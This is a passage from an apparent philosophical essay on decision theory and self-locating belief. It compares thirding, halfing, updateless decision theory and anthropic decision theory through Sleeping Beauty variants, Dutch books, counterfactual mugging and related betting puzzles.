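If she is in a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two simulations at that waking disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Cooperating then makes Theodora more likely to cooperate by 2/3. This earns Dorothea 3 if Theodora also cooperates at her other waking. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. The causal advantage of cooperating is therefore

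$$\tfrac67 \times 4p(1-p)F(p) - \tfrac17 \times 2.$$

This is one-seventh of the slope of the ex ante value at p. The best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. The slope there is zero, so a causal thirder who expects to follow this policy has no reason to change it. But the slope is also zero at about 0.36, which is the worst policy available to her and is worth about 1.68. If she expects to follow that policy, she has no reason to change it either. The same is true of always defecting, which is worth about 2.08.

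A finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function exactly only if the function can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. F(p) = 4p(1 − p) cannot be reproduced this way. A dependant with this function never cooperates if the agent always performs the same act, but is certain to cooperate if she tosses a fair coin. Someone who saw only a finite sample of her acts could not behave this way, because a fair coin sometimes produces the same act throughout the sample, and the observer would then have to defect, as if the agent always acted that way.

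The agent can approximate any continuous function increasingly closely by imagining more simulations. Some sequence of policies that pass the causal test in these models will then approach the best policies for the real problem. This result is limited, because a badly chosen series of models can add small ripples to the function. Each ripple creates new points where the slope is zero, and with enough ripples any policy can be the limit of policies that pass the test.

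The causal test depends only on slopes, so a model needs to be accurate only near the policy that the agent expects to follow. Cooper and colleagues use this in a method they call generalised generalised thirding, which does not mention simulations. The agent assigns each dependant a weight ρ. She also assigns it a transformation function τ, which gives the probability that the dependant performs the first act if she is that dependant and chooses a particular act. With two acts, a and b, these must satisfy

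$$p\,\tau(a) + (1-p)\,\tau(b) = F(p) \quad \text{and} \quad \rho\,[\tau(a) - \tau(b)] = F'(p).$$

The first condition makes her suppositions match, on average, how the dependant actually behaves. The second ensures that the weight times the difference her act would make equals the rate at which the dependant's behaviour changes with her policy. Her credence that she is at a point is then proportional to the expected number of times the point occurs, multiplied by the weight of the dependant who acts there.

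In the example where the predictor is right three times in four, F′ is 1/2. The agent can set ρ = 1 and suppose that, if she is the predictor, one-boxing fills the box with probability 3/4 and two-boxing fills it with probability 1/4. Since she gives credence 1/2 to being the predictor, one-boxing is better by ½ × 500,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $249,500.

The method also covers cases that no finite number of simulations can reproduce. In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug gives Dorothea a 20% chance of choosing at random, and Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). The best policy is always to cooperate. If Dorothea expects to do so, she can use a weight of 1 throughout, which gives her credence 1/3 in being herself and 2/3 in being at one of Theodora's wakings. Cooperating loses 1.6 in the first case and gains 1.2 in the second, so it is better by 2/3 × 1.2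 − 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.27.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, if every dependence function is differentiable, a policy passes the causal test exactly when the slope of the ex ante value at that policy is zero or negative in the direction of every act. Every ex ante optimal policy therefore passes, but other policies can pass too, as Dorothea's worst one does. The result still holds when the agent can have several observations. She then applies the method to each one separately, holding her policy on the others fixed.

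### Where no self-locating belief helps

The theorem fails if a dependant's behaviour can change discontinuously. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance, however small, that the agent will drink it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1 to her, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. The best policy is never to drink.

If she expects to follow this policy, she also expects the wine to be safe. If she is the real agent, she would gain 1 by drinking. If she is the prediction, she does not care what she does, because the real agent will not drink anyway. So if she gives any credence to being the real agent, she wants to drink.

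Cooper and colleagues show that every theory of self-locating belief fails here if it meets two modest conditions, which are that it is faithful and that it is not fanciful. A faithful theory gives some credence to being any exact copy of the agent that has a chance of existing, and treats her act as making the copy's matching act more likely. A theory is fanciful if it gives any credence to a point that had no prior chance of occurring. An evidential decision theorist has no difficulty with the wine, because drinking it would be conclusive evidence that it was poisoned.

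Giving up these conditions does not help much. Cooper and colleagues consider dependants whose behaviour follows the agent's policy in small steps instead of smoothly. In some of these problems, a theory that always lets a causal decision theorist follow the best policy must also let her follow any policy that gives both acts some probability, so it would give her almost no guidance.

Another failure occurs without jumps, so it avoids the possible objection that a predictor who can detect an arbitrarily small chance of drinking is unrealistic. In a variant of the sale of two boxes at $1 each, the seller simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the buyer and his simulation can toss separate coins, the buyer does best by buying a box at random, for an average gain of 50 cents.

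Suppose instead that their choices always match. Any box he buys will then be empty, so he should buy neither. But if he follows CDT and expects to buy neither, he thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3 and that buying one would gain him 50 cents on average. If he is the simulation, he expects the real buyer to buy nothing, so his choice makes no difference. So any credence in being the real buyer is enough to make him want to buy.

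### Credences that ignore the walls or follow the bets

Generalised generalised thirding also gives the right answer in the three rooms. If Beauty's policy for the white room also determines what she does in the black room, she gives credence 1/6 to each of the six white and black wakings. As a causal decision theorist, she values bet 2 at −2 and refuses it. But she also gives credence 1/2 to being in a black room, even though she is looking at white walls.

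Cooper and colleagues accept this deliberately because they want theories that can give credence to points where the agent would have made different observations. Their ban on fanciful theories doesn't rule this out, because every black waking had some prior chance of occurring. Still, this credence is hard to take literally. If somebody offered Beauty an even bet that the walls were black, she should refuse without hesitation.

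A defender can reply that her choice about that bet would not be evidence about the black room, where she would choose differently. The black wakings would therefore not be among her candidate locations while she considered the bet. But then her credence about the colour of the walls would depend on which bet someone had just offered her.

For the same reason, Conitzer was reluctant to leave the grey wakings out of the reference class. The proposal does give a reason to leave them out, since nothing in the grey room depends on her choice about bet 2. But that reason makes her credences depend on the bets, as he feared.

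Two simultaneous offers show how awkward this is for an evidential decision theorist. One bookie offers a bet in both the white and the black room, and another offers a bet only in the white room. Each bet wins g if the second coin landed Opposite and loses L if it landed Grey. In advance, either bet is worth accepting only when L is below 2g. Let q be Beauty's credence in Opposite when she sees white. For the first bet, she compares 2gq with L(1 − q), and reaches the right verdict at all stakes only if q is 1/2. For the second, she compares gq with L(1 − q), and needs q to be 2/3. She may have to decide on both bets at the same moment, but no single credence about the coin is right for both.

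A causal thirder does not have this problem. She can keep a credence of 1/6 in each of the six wakings for both bets. If she is in a black room, her choice does not affect the second bet, so those wakings add nothing to its value, and she accepts either bet only when L is below 2g. Cooper and colleagues also require that self-locating beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so changing the stakes alone would not change her credences. But the even bet on the colour of the walls is still a problem for her, because it changes which points depend on her choice.

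Her credences are also partly arbitrary. In the example of the predictor who is right three times in four, an agent who expects to take one box could use a weight of 2 instead of 1 and suppose that her act makes half as much difference if she is the predictor. Her credence in being the predictor would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. One-boxing would be better by about $166,333 instead of $249,500, but her decision would be the same. Infinitely many other weights would work too. Since nothing she observes or decides favours one of these credences over another, they are hard to see as opinions about where she is. They look more like weights chosen so that causal reasoning will support a policy she already favoured.

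## The view that the policy should be chosen before updating

If Beauty has to adjust her credences until they support the best policy, she might as well choose that policy directly. She can do this using the beliefs she held on Sunday, without any opinion about where she is now. She can still treat her choice in the white room as evidence about her choice in the black room. But when she compares her options, she gives each world the probability it had before she saw the walls.

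Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a rule of this kind, now known as updateless decision theory. As the online reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, an ordinary evidential decision theorist conditions on both her act and her observation o, and the first version of Dai's theory simply drops o. A later version has her choose a whole policy π, using her prior P:

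$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_z P(z \mid \pi)\,u(z)$$

She then performs whatever act π* prescribes for o. The sum is the policy's ex ante value. For the policy of accepting bet 2 in Conitzer's three rooms, it has one term for each world:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac14(-24)}_{WG} + \underbrace{\tfrac14(18)}_{WO} + \underbrace{\tfrac14(18)}_{BO} + \underbrace{\tfrac14(-24)}_{BG} = -3$$

The last term is the loss in BG, which Beauty left out when she updated on the white walls. When she includes that loss, she refuses.

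She also refuses if her choice in the white room is only weak evidence about the black room. Accepting in either room is worth −1.5 by itself, judged by her prior. If accepting in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black room by d, it is worth −1.5(1 + d) in total, which is negative for every d from 0 to 1. She also correctly judges the two simultaneous offers that required different credences in Opposite. With a probability of 1/4 for each world, she accepts either bet only when L is below 2g.

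Like a causal thirder in an additive game, she is safe from Dutch books if she knows in advance which bets a bookie might offer and when.

### When it is safe to ignore a world

Dai describes the agent as a computer program and each possible world as a larger program that may run it on various inputs. The agent can ignore a world if that world never runs the agent on its present input and is logically independent of the agent's output. BG meets the first condition because it has no white room, but it fails the second if Beauty's choice on seeing white is correlated with her choice on seeing black. Someone who updates discards BG because it meets the first condition, whether or not it meets the second.

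An updateless agent can still learn from experience, because the best policy often prescribes different acts after different observations. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent predicts the colour of each ball before it is drawn. With a suitable scoring rule, the best policy is to announce the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. The agent announces 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, which are the same numbers an updating agent would announce.

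Dai's first version can fail when an agent must coordinate her choices on different observations. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows her the result and lets her take $10 or $20, but pays her nothing if she would have chosen differently on the other result. If she expects that she would have taken $10 on the other result, the first version tells her to take $10 now. The evidential halfer who kept choosing left in an earlier example was stuck for the same reason. Comparing whole policies solves the problem, because the best policy is plainly to take $20 on both results. McAllister formally defines both versions in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011).

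### The calculator bet

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar view using a simpler bet. An agent gives even odds to a mathematical statement, such as that 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159. She checks it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, and it shows "true". The universe is so large that N copies of her are doing the same thing, with calculators that fail independently, and she cares about the copies' total winnings. Every copy who saw "true" can take a bet that wins 1 if the statement is true and loses L if it is false.

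Suppose she first updates to 99%. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies saw "true" and will bet as she does. If it is false, only 0.01N copies did. She therefore values accepting at

$$0.99 \times 0.99N - 0.01 \times 0.01N L,$$

which is positive whenever L is below 9,801. She bets as if she were about 99.99% sure. Judged before anyone used a calculator, the policy of accepting is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.99N - \tfrac12 \times 0.01N L,$$

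and this is positive only when L is below 99. If L is 1,000, she expects the copies to gain about 0.88N by accepting, although the policy loses them about 4.5N on average.

She has counted the calculator's reliability twice, once in her credence and once in the number of copies who bet with her, which gives the squared weighting of an evidential thirder. Christiano thinks an evidential agent who cares about all her copies cannot avoid counting them, so she has to give up the earlier step of updating.

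He argues that she gives up less by doing this than it seems. People usually defend Bayesian updating either by counting the observers who would see what the agent sees or by showing that she would otherwise accept a Dutch book. Both arguments are about how she should bet. If she starts from even odds and counts her copies, she already bets at 99 to 1, so the arguments give her no reason to start the calculation from 99%. On this view, her "credence" of 99% describes the odds she ends up accepting.

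However, the calculator bet does not count against every kind of updating. In so large a universe, some copies see "true" whether or not the statement is true. An evidential halfer therefore rules out nothing, keeps her credence at 1/2 and bets at 99 to 1. Her bet is sensible, but her credence is strange, since it would stay at 1/2 however reliable the calculator was. Halfing no longer leads her to bet sensibly when there are few worlds and some of them lack her observation, as in the three rooms. An updateless theorist therefore needs cases like the three rooms to argue against halfers.

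The double counting also depends on which copies she controls. Suppose either all the copies bet on whatever answer their own calculators display, or none of them does. If they bet, 99% of them win whether the statement is true or false, so accepting is worth N(0.99 − 0.01L) whatever her credence. She can then update and still bet at the right odds. The same is true if one fault affects every calculator, because all N copies then see the same display, and the number who see what she sees no longer depends on whether the statement is true.

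Lukas Finnveden gives a more extreme example against combining EDT with thirding. An agent who cares only about the money a charity receives can donate $10 or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also cheaply create copies of herself with any experiences she likes. She considers buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies whose observations match her present ones. If she follows this plan, a winning world contains 1,001 points that she cannot tell apart from her own and a losing world contains one. As a thirder, her credence that the ticket wins, given that she follows the plan, is

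$$\frac{0.01 \times 1001}{0.01 \times 1001 + 0.99 \times 1} = 0.91.$$

She therefore expects the plan to raise $91 and prefers it to donating $10, even though the plan's ex ante value is $1. The copies bring in no money and only make her more confident that she has won. An updateless agent keeps the probability of winning at 1% and donates the $10, as does an evidential halfer.

Finnveden adds that reinforcement learning could train identical AI agents with a shared reward to make the calculator mistake, because more of them learn from each win than from each loss.

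### Psy-Kosh's problem

The argument also works without copies or memory loss, as the forum participant Psy-Kosh showed in the comment *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?* In the comment's example, 20 people can agree on a plan beforehand. A coin flip decides whether they draw from a bucket of 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or from a bucket of 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble, and everyone with a green one votes on a deal that needs unanimous consent. Anyone who draws green should be 90% confident that most of the marbles are green. Psy-Kosh concluded that if acting on this confidence is a mistake, the problem is with ordinary Bayesian updating, since everyone knows who and where they are.

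The post *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates the puzzle with ten people and specific payoffs. If a coin lands Heads, one of the ten, chosen at random, becomes a decider. If it lands Tails, nine do. Each decider learns only that she is a decider, and then answers "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say nay, a charity receives $700. If they all say yea, it receives $1,000 after Tails but only $100 after Heads. If they disagree, it receives nothing.

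Before participants learn whether they are deciders, a plan to say yea is worth ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 100 = 550, so the group should agree on nay, which is worth 700. But once a participant learns that she is a decider, her credence in Tails rises to 0.9. If she expects the other deciders to answer as she does, yea is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910 to her, so she says yea.

From her point of view, there are 20 equally likely cases, because after Heads any of the ten could be the only decider and after Tails any of the ten could be the one left out:

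| | Heads | Tails | Average donation if deciders say yea |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a decider | 1 case | 9 cases | 910 |
| She is not a decider | 9 cases | 1 case | 190 |
| All cases | 10 cases | 10 cases | 550 |

When she learns that she is a decider, she discards the ten cases in the second row, in which only other people decide. In nine of these, the coin lands Heads and a single colleague says yea, which costs the charity $600. Every decider leaves out the same kind of cases. Halfers and thirders can't disagree here, since she is a decider at most once in any world.

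Under CDT, what she should say depends on what she expects the other deciders to say. If she expects them to say yea, her own yea is worth 910 and nay is worth 70. If she expects them to say nay, nay is worth 700 and yea is worth 10. A group of causal decision theorists could therefore keep to either plan.

Some commenters proposed that she should update but take credit only for her share of a joint decision. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110 and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140, so she says nay. Sharing the credit would also lead Beauty to refuse bet 2 in the white room. But someone who cares only about the charity seems to have no reason to value $1,000 less because eight other people helped bring it about.

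### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2017) works out a related theory in detail in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. He notes that Dutch books do not decide between halfing and thirding, and concludes that probability is the wrong tool for questions about one's location. The agents in his theory use only the probabilities that an outside observer would give to each world.

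In his main example, Beauty can buy a coupon at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. If she pays x and all the money goes to one cause, her policy is worth

$$\tfrac12 \times 2(1-x) - \tfrac12 x = 1 - \tfrac32 x,$$

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she instead thinks of her wakings as separate people and cares about their average welfare, the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she should pay no more than £1/2. These are the prices one would expect from a thirder and a halfer respectively, but the difference between them comes entirely from what she values.

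Selfishness can lead to either price. Suppose the coin creates one person after Heads and two after Tails, and each cares only about herself. If she thinks of herself as a particular physical person, there is a 1/4 chance that the coin lands Heads and someone else exists instead of her. She ignores that person's loss, so buying a coupon at price x is worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x to her, and she will pay at most £2/3. If she identifies with anyone psychologically identical to her who exists after Heads, she counts that loss too and will pay at most £1/2.

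Armstrong also finds a parallel to the halfer's reference class. If Beauty cares about the average welfare of a population that includes other people, her limit rises from £1/2 towards £2/3 as that population grows. The question of whose welfare she cares about replaces that of which observers belong in the reference class.

To cover agents who are not identical, Armstrong introduces linkings, which restrict the combinations of choices that two agents might make. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, if two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma both believe that they will choose alike, each has reason to cooperate, and they do choose alike. The belief that they will choose differently is not self-confirming, because it gives both players reason to defect, and they then choose alike. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming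 linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected value given that linking, using the outside observer's probabilities. If Beauty links her choices in the white and black rooms and pools her winnings, she values bet 2 at −3 and refuses it.

Armstrong calls his theory the anthropic version of updateless decision theory and recommends it for its practical advantages, without claiming it is the ideal theory of choice. It is incomplete because it has no rule for how agents should settle on a linking when several are available and they prefer different ones.

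### Paying for something that did not happen

Updateless choice has a drawback, which is clearest in a case from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. He published it in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, five months before Dai proposed his rule. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands Tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands Heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after Tails. She learns all this only after the coin has landed Tails.

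In advance, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. Evidential and causal decision theorists who update on Tails both refuse. The Heads world plays the same role as BG, because it depends on the agent's policy and her evidence excludes it.

But this payment is harder to accept than refusing bet 2. In the white room, Beauty does not know whether she would win or lose, and if the world is WG she is better off for having refused. Nesov's agent knows that she will lose $100 by paying and get nothing in return. By paying, she violates a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent is certain what she would get from each option, she should choose the best one.

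Defenders of paying point out that Omega gives the $10,000 only to people who would pay, so anyone would want to be such a person before the toss. Their opponents can accept this. It may be rational to bind oneself in advance, or to cultivate a disposition to pay, even if it is not rational to pay once the coin has landed. Commenters on Nesov's post also asked what an agent should do if Omega demanded that she murder 15 people for a benefit she could have received only after Heads.

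A symmetrical version of Nesov's case does not show that an agent should pay in the original, though it seems to help the defenders. In this version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead whichever way the coin lands, while someone who never pays gets nothing. But an evidential agent can pay here even if she updates. If her choice after Heads is evidence about what she would have done after Tails, paying is good news about money she might actually receive.

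A better case for the defenders comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A homeowner does not know whether she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A reliable predictor will send her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: she has termites, or she will pay on receiving the letter. Once it arrives, paying is strong evidence that her house is free of termites, so an evidential decision theorist who updates on the letter will pay. But her policy affects only when the letter comes, not whether she has termites. If she is disposed to pay, she gets it when the house is sound and loses $1,000. If she is disposed to refuse, she gets it when there are termites and loses nothing extra. An updateless agent therefore refuses. When the updating agent considers paying, she leaves out the case where she has termites and no letter arrives.

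Whether to pay in Nesov's case may also depend on what the agent values. A commenter on *SUDT*, a post about a simplified updateless theory, objected that such a theory cannot settle the case unless it has a rule excluding selfish values. The reply was that a decision problem must specify the agent's values before any theory can be applied to it. Christiano also treats the question as one about values or identity. He imagines two copies, A and B. A can press a button to lose $1 and give B $2. Before they learn their letters, both have reason to press. Once A learns its letter, pressing makes sense only if A still cares about B. In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, one defender of updating rejects caring about worlds that are not actual.

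### Which prior to use

In the three rooms, the beliefs to judge from are clearly the ones Beauty held on Sunday. Nesov's agent never held corresponding beliefs, because she learned Omega's terms and the result of the toss together. She has to construct a state of belief that includes the terms but not the result, and it is unclear what else that state should include.

An agent who chooses her policy before updating may decide differently depending on her prior. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a rival predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the prior probability that No-mega turns up, given that one of the two does. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If the agent thought the two predictors equally likely beforehand,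 she should refuse. By the time Omega asks for the money, she knows which predictor has come, but she can't set p to zero on that basis without updating. Both predictors are very improbable, but only their relative probability matters.

She might look for a principle that selects the right prior, such as using her earliest beliefs, but these are often confused or false, and an adult has little reason to let them govern her choices. Dai's formulation instead treats the probabilities of possible worlds as part of the agent's preferences, so they can express how much she cares about what happens in each. This removes the need to find the correct prior. Two people with the same evidence, who want the same things within each world, may then disagree about paying Omega without either being mistaken.

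Mathematical facts make the question harder still. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is odd. If the digit is odd and the agent's prior includes all of arithmetic, the prior gives an even digit zero probability, and she should not pay. She pays only if she judges as though she did not know the digit, even after working it out. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls a theory of this kind of uncertainty essential but says that nobody has properly formalised one. The calculator bet has the same problem, since someone who knew all of arithmetic would never have given the statement even odds.

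## The view that an updating evidential agent makes no mistake

An evidential decision theorist can avoid the question of which prior to go back to by not going back to one. When Beauty sees white walls, she knows that she is not in BG, and she may ask why a loss that will not happen should count against a bet. Anthony DiGiovanni defends this attitude in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. On this view, she should consider how likely each world is given all her evidence and what her act is evidence for, then choose the act with the highest expected value. It does not matter that she would have rejected the resulting policy on Sunday, because she is not deciding then.

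DiGiovanni mainly defends combining EDT with thirding or with a wide reference class. The argument also applies to the three rooms, because Beauty's credences on seeing white are 1/3 each under those rules too.

Her position looks better once we include the bet she already holds. Suppose she bought bet 1 on Sunday and now sees white. If she accepts bet 2 whenever she gets the chance, she loses 2 overall. If she refuses it, she ends up 22 ahead in WG and 20 behind in each of WO and BO, for an average loss of 6. On her present evidence, accepting therefore reduces her expected loss by 4, even if she knows the bookie's whole scheme. Refusing looked better on Sunday only because BG was still possible, and she would have ended up 22 ahead there too.

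### Which acts are available

DiGiovanni's answer to Dutch books depends on whether Beauty can commit herself in advance. If she can, committing is one of the acts available to her on Sunday. She has no evidence from the experiment yet, so EDT recommends committing to take only the good bet, and nobody can exploit her. If she can't commit, she decides after waking, when she has new evidence, and takes the second bet because she believes it is a good one. In both cases she chooses the available act that is best by her current beliefs.

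One objection is that someone who would commit to ignoring a rule for forming beliefs does not really endorse that rule. DiGiovanni replies that EDT only ranks available acts. After committing, Beauty has no choice left to make about the second bet, so refusing it doesn't override her beliefs.

Another objector might hold, as a basic principle, that choices should always be optimal according to the agent's prior. DiGiovanni admits having no refutation of this. But someone who assumes this principle doesn't need a Dutch book, which is supposed to persuade people who don't already accept it.

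### Betting odds and credences

The double-counting complaint is that an evidential agent bets at odds that do not match her credence. In the calculator bet, she is 99% confident but bets as if she were almost certain. DiGiovanni sees nothing wrong with this. Her credence measures how likely a world is, and the size of her bet also reflects how many other choices in that world are correlated with hers. If one world is more likely than another and also contains more of these choices, she should take both facts into account.

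Other philosophers have separated odds from credences for different reasons. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, used his Dutch book to argue that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, reply that he wrongly assumes that her credences should match the odds she considers fair. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, found that criticism unconvincing, although they had other worries about Hitchcock's argument. In simple cases, the odds someone should accept can certainly differ from her credences. For example, she may be 90% sure that she will make no bets today, but she should not bet on it at any odds, because placing the bet would make her lose it.

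A critic commenting on DiGiovanni's post compared combining thirding with EDT to a mistake in mixing purple paint. One recipe adds red before blue and another adds it after. Both work, but a person who follows both adds red twice. On this analogy, an evidential thirder twice allows for the extra waking after Tails. DiGiovanni answered that thirding concerns what to believe and EDT concerns what to do, so they are not rival recipes. The critic's standard for correct odds was that they systematically lead to winning. The evidential thirder does badly by that standard, since she loses in every run of Briggs's scheme. DiGiovanni can only reply that a person who expects to be in such a scheme should commit herself beforehand, and that a person already in one should not judge her bet by how the policy would have done on average.

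### Choosing beliefs for the bets they lead to

DiGiovanni defines "pragmatism" as the view that a rule for forming beliefs is justified only if the agent does well by acting on it. On this view, an agent who follows EDT should be a halfer and one who follows CDT should be a thirder. But people are often unsure which decision theory is right, and it would be odd to become more confident that a coin landed Heads because of an argument about Newcomb's problem. The agent's credence in Heads would also depend on how much she cares about copies of her or her other wakings. If she cares only about what happens to her at this moment, she has no extra winnings to count, and the objection to evidential thirding disappears.

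DiGiovanni also imagines someone whose whole life consists of one decision. No bookie could exploit her over time, and she would have no long run of bets whose results could average out, yet she would still have reason to form some beliefs rather than others.

If beliefs need a justification of their own, DiGiovanni offers one for thirding and for wide reference classes. Suppose that "I" refers to a first-person perspective which could have belonged to any observer in a world w. The probability that I observe x in that world is then

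$$P(\text{I exist} \mid w) \times \frac{\text{number of observers in } w \text{ who observe } x}{\text{number of observers in } w}.$$

If I was bound to exist in any world with suitable conditions, the first factor is 1 and the formula gives the rule for a wide reference class. If I was more likely to exist the more observers there were, the number of observers cancels and the formula gives thirding. A halfer can reject the starting point by saying that I could only have been the observer I am. One commenter complained that DiGiovanni simply assumes the alternative. DiGiovanni claims only that the alternative is plausible, so the derivation explains why someone might be a thirder but gives a committed halfer little reason to switch.

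The last part of the case against pragmatism is that halfing does not always produce good bets either. The three rooms already show this for agents who choose alike on different evidence. DiGiovanni adds a case where people have the same evidence but may choose differently. Ten people enter a room. If a coin lands Heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands Tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins 1 + C on Heads and loses 1 on Tails. In advance, the group's expected gain from a policy of accepting is

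$$\tfrac12(1+C) - \tfrac12 \times 10,$$

so they should accept only if C is greater than 9.

An evidential halfer in a red jacket keeps her credence in Heads at 1/2. She would get the right answer if she were sure the others would choose as she does, but unconscious differences between them might affect their choices. Suppose her accepting raises the probability that each of the others accepts by only 1/2. If the coin landed Tails, she then attributes a loss of 1 + 9/2 = 5.5 to her choice instead of 10. When C is 6, she values accepting at ½ × 7 − ½ × 5.5 = +0.75, although the policy is worth −1.5 to the group. An evidential thirder makes the opposite mistake. She gives Tails ten times as much weight as Heads, and refuses unless C is greater than 54.

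So no single rule for self-locating belief makes an evidential agent's choices optimal in advance at every strength of correlation. DiGiovanni concludes that the ex ante test is no reason to prefer halfing. The critic with the paint analogy called this an appeal to two wrongs, since a flaw in EDT does not excuse adding another. Someone who already accepts the test will agree with the critic and conclude that evidential agents should not update at all, or that we should reject EDT. The examples help DiGiovanni only against people who thought halfing was enough to make EDT pass the test.

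### When the bookie knows too much

The requirement that a bookie have no inside information rules out the scheme against thirders in which he comes only on Mondays. Conitzer adds that the whole process behind the offers matters, not just what the bookie knows. If the bookie doesn't know what day it is but an accomplice keeps him out of Beauty's room on Tuesdays, the scheme is no better as evidence that she is irrational.

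We can test the scheme by telling Beauty how the offers come about and seeing whether an offer then gives her new information. If she knows about the accomplice, she can infer from the bookie's arrival that it is Monday, so the scheme fails.

Conitzer's own Dutch book passes this check. The bookie offers bet 2 every time the walls are white, so once Beauty has seen the walls, the offer gives her no further evidence. Even if she hears his entire strategy on Sunday, her credences on waking will still be 1/3 each. Conitzer thinks this is perhaps the strongest sign that she is irrational, because she understands what the bookie is doing and still accepts a sure loss.

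### Whether a known loss can be rational

DiGiovanni's agent can agree that the bookie plays fair and still deny that she has made a mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends causal halfers in this way. In its example, Beauty holds a bet that cost $65 and pays $140 on Tails. At each waking, she can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 on Heads. If she buys every ticket, she loses $5 however the coin lands. A commenter objected that buying must be irrational because she does lose money.

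Schwarz's reply first supposes that refusing is the rational choice. If Beauty is rational, she then knows that she also refuses at any other waking. Buying a ticket now would leave her $5 down after Heads and $35 up after Tails, an average gain of $15, while refusing would gain her only $5 on average. She would therefore have reason to buy. Refusing on both days would be better than buying on both days, but she never chooses between those two options.

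The evidential agent in the white room can't use this argument, because she would refuse bet 2 if she held her choice in the black room fixed. But she can make a similar point in evidential terms, because given what she knows in the white room, her expected loss if she refuses is 6. Like Schwarz's Beauty, she prefers the losing option when she takes it, and her preferences at that time are consistent.

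There is a wider dispute about whether consistency at each moment is enough. In a comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni cites Brian Hedden's 2015 book on time-slice rationality. Everyone accepts that several people can act rationally and predictably end up worse off together. Hedden argues that the same is true of one person at different times, and that Dutch book arguments spread over time beg the question by assuming otherwise. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern credit David Christensen with a similar comparison between a person over time and a group. Easwaran and Stern agree that there is no general rational pressure to keep one's credences coherent over time, but argue that there is such pressure in particular cases.

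The comparison with groups is weakest when the members want the same thing, unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Rabinowicz hoped to use a puzzle about hats to construct a Dutch book against people with common priors and common goals who receive different information and decide independently. Conitzer's two Beauties with a joint account are in that position, and so is a single Beauty who wants the most money by the end of the week. Hedden's argument gives her a reason not to treat her other wakings as special, but it doesn't explain why agents with identical aims should be content to frustrate those aims.

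Every world contains a white or a black room, so a single Beauty also knows on Sunday that at some waking she will value bet 2 at +4, although she now values the policy of accepting it at −3. This is odd, because new evidence can usually turn out either way. Here the bad news comes in the grey room, where she learns that the second coin landed Grey but has no bet to refuse. In the two-person version, each Beauty has a 1/4 chance of not being woken, so neither can be sure in advance that she will come to favour the bet. Their updating is ordinary, but the loss now results from two people's choices. The defender can therefore question the updating situation in the single-Beauty version and the idea of a shared mistake in the two-person version.

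Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, raises a different doubt about what these schemes reveal. In Milano's model, Beauty has a prior probability α that today is Monday if the coin lands Heads, which leaves 1 − α for the possibility that it is Tuesday and she is asleep. When she learns that she is awake today, her credence in Heads becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This is 1/3 if α is 1/2, as thirders hold, and 1/2 if α is 1, as halfers hold. Both update by ordinary conditioning and disagree only about the prior. Yet Hitchcock's bookie can exploit the halfer, even though Teller's theorem seems to imply that people who update this way can't be exploited.

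Milano explains that the theorem covers bets at two times, before and after the agent learns something. Hitchcock's bookie sells an extra bet after Tails. Conditioning is therefore necessary for avoiding sure losses, but not sufficient when the number of bets can vary. Milano suggests that perhaps only pairs of bets reveal what an agent believes, because in longer series the agent also has to coordinate her choices.

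This would rule out Conitzer's scheme as well, since Beauty makes two bets if the second coin lands Grey and three if it lands Opposite. But Conitzer is testing her decision theory, and he wants to know how she coordinates her choices. The problem also does not depend on a sure loss, since a policy of accepting bet 2 still loses 3 on average without a bet on Sunday.

### Binding oneself in advance

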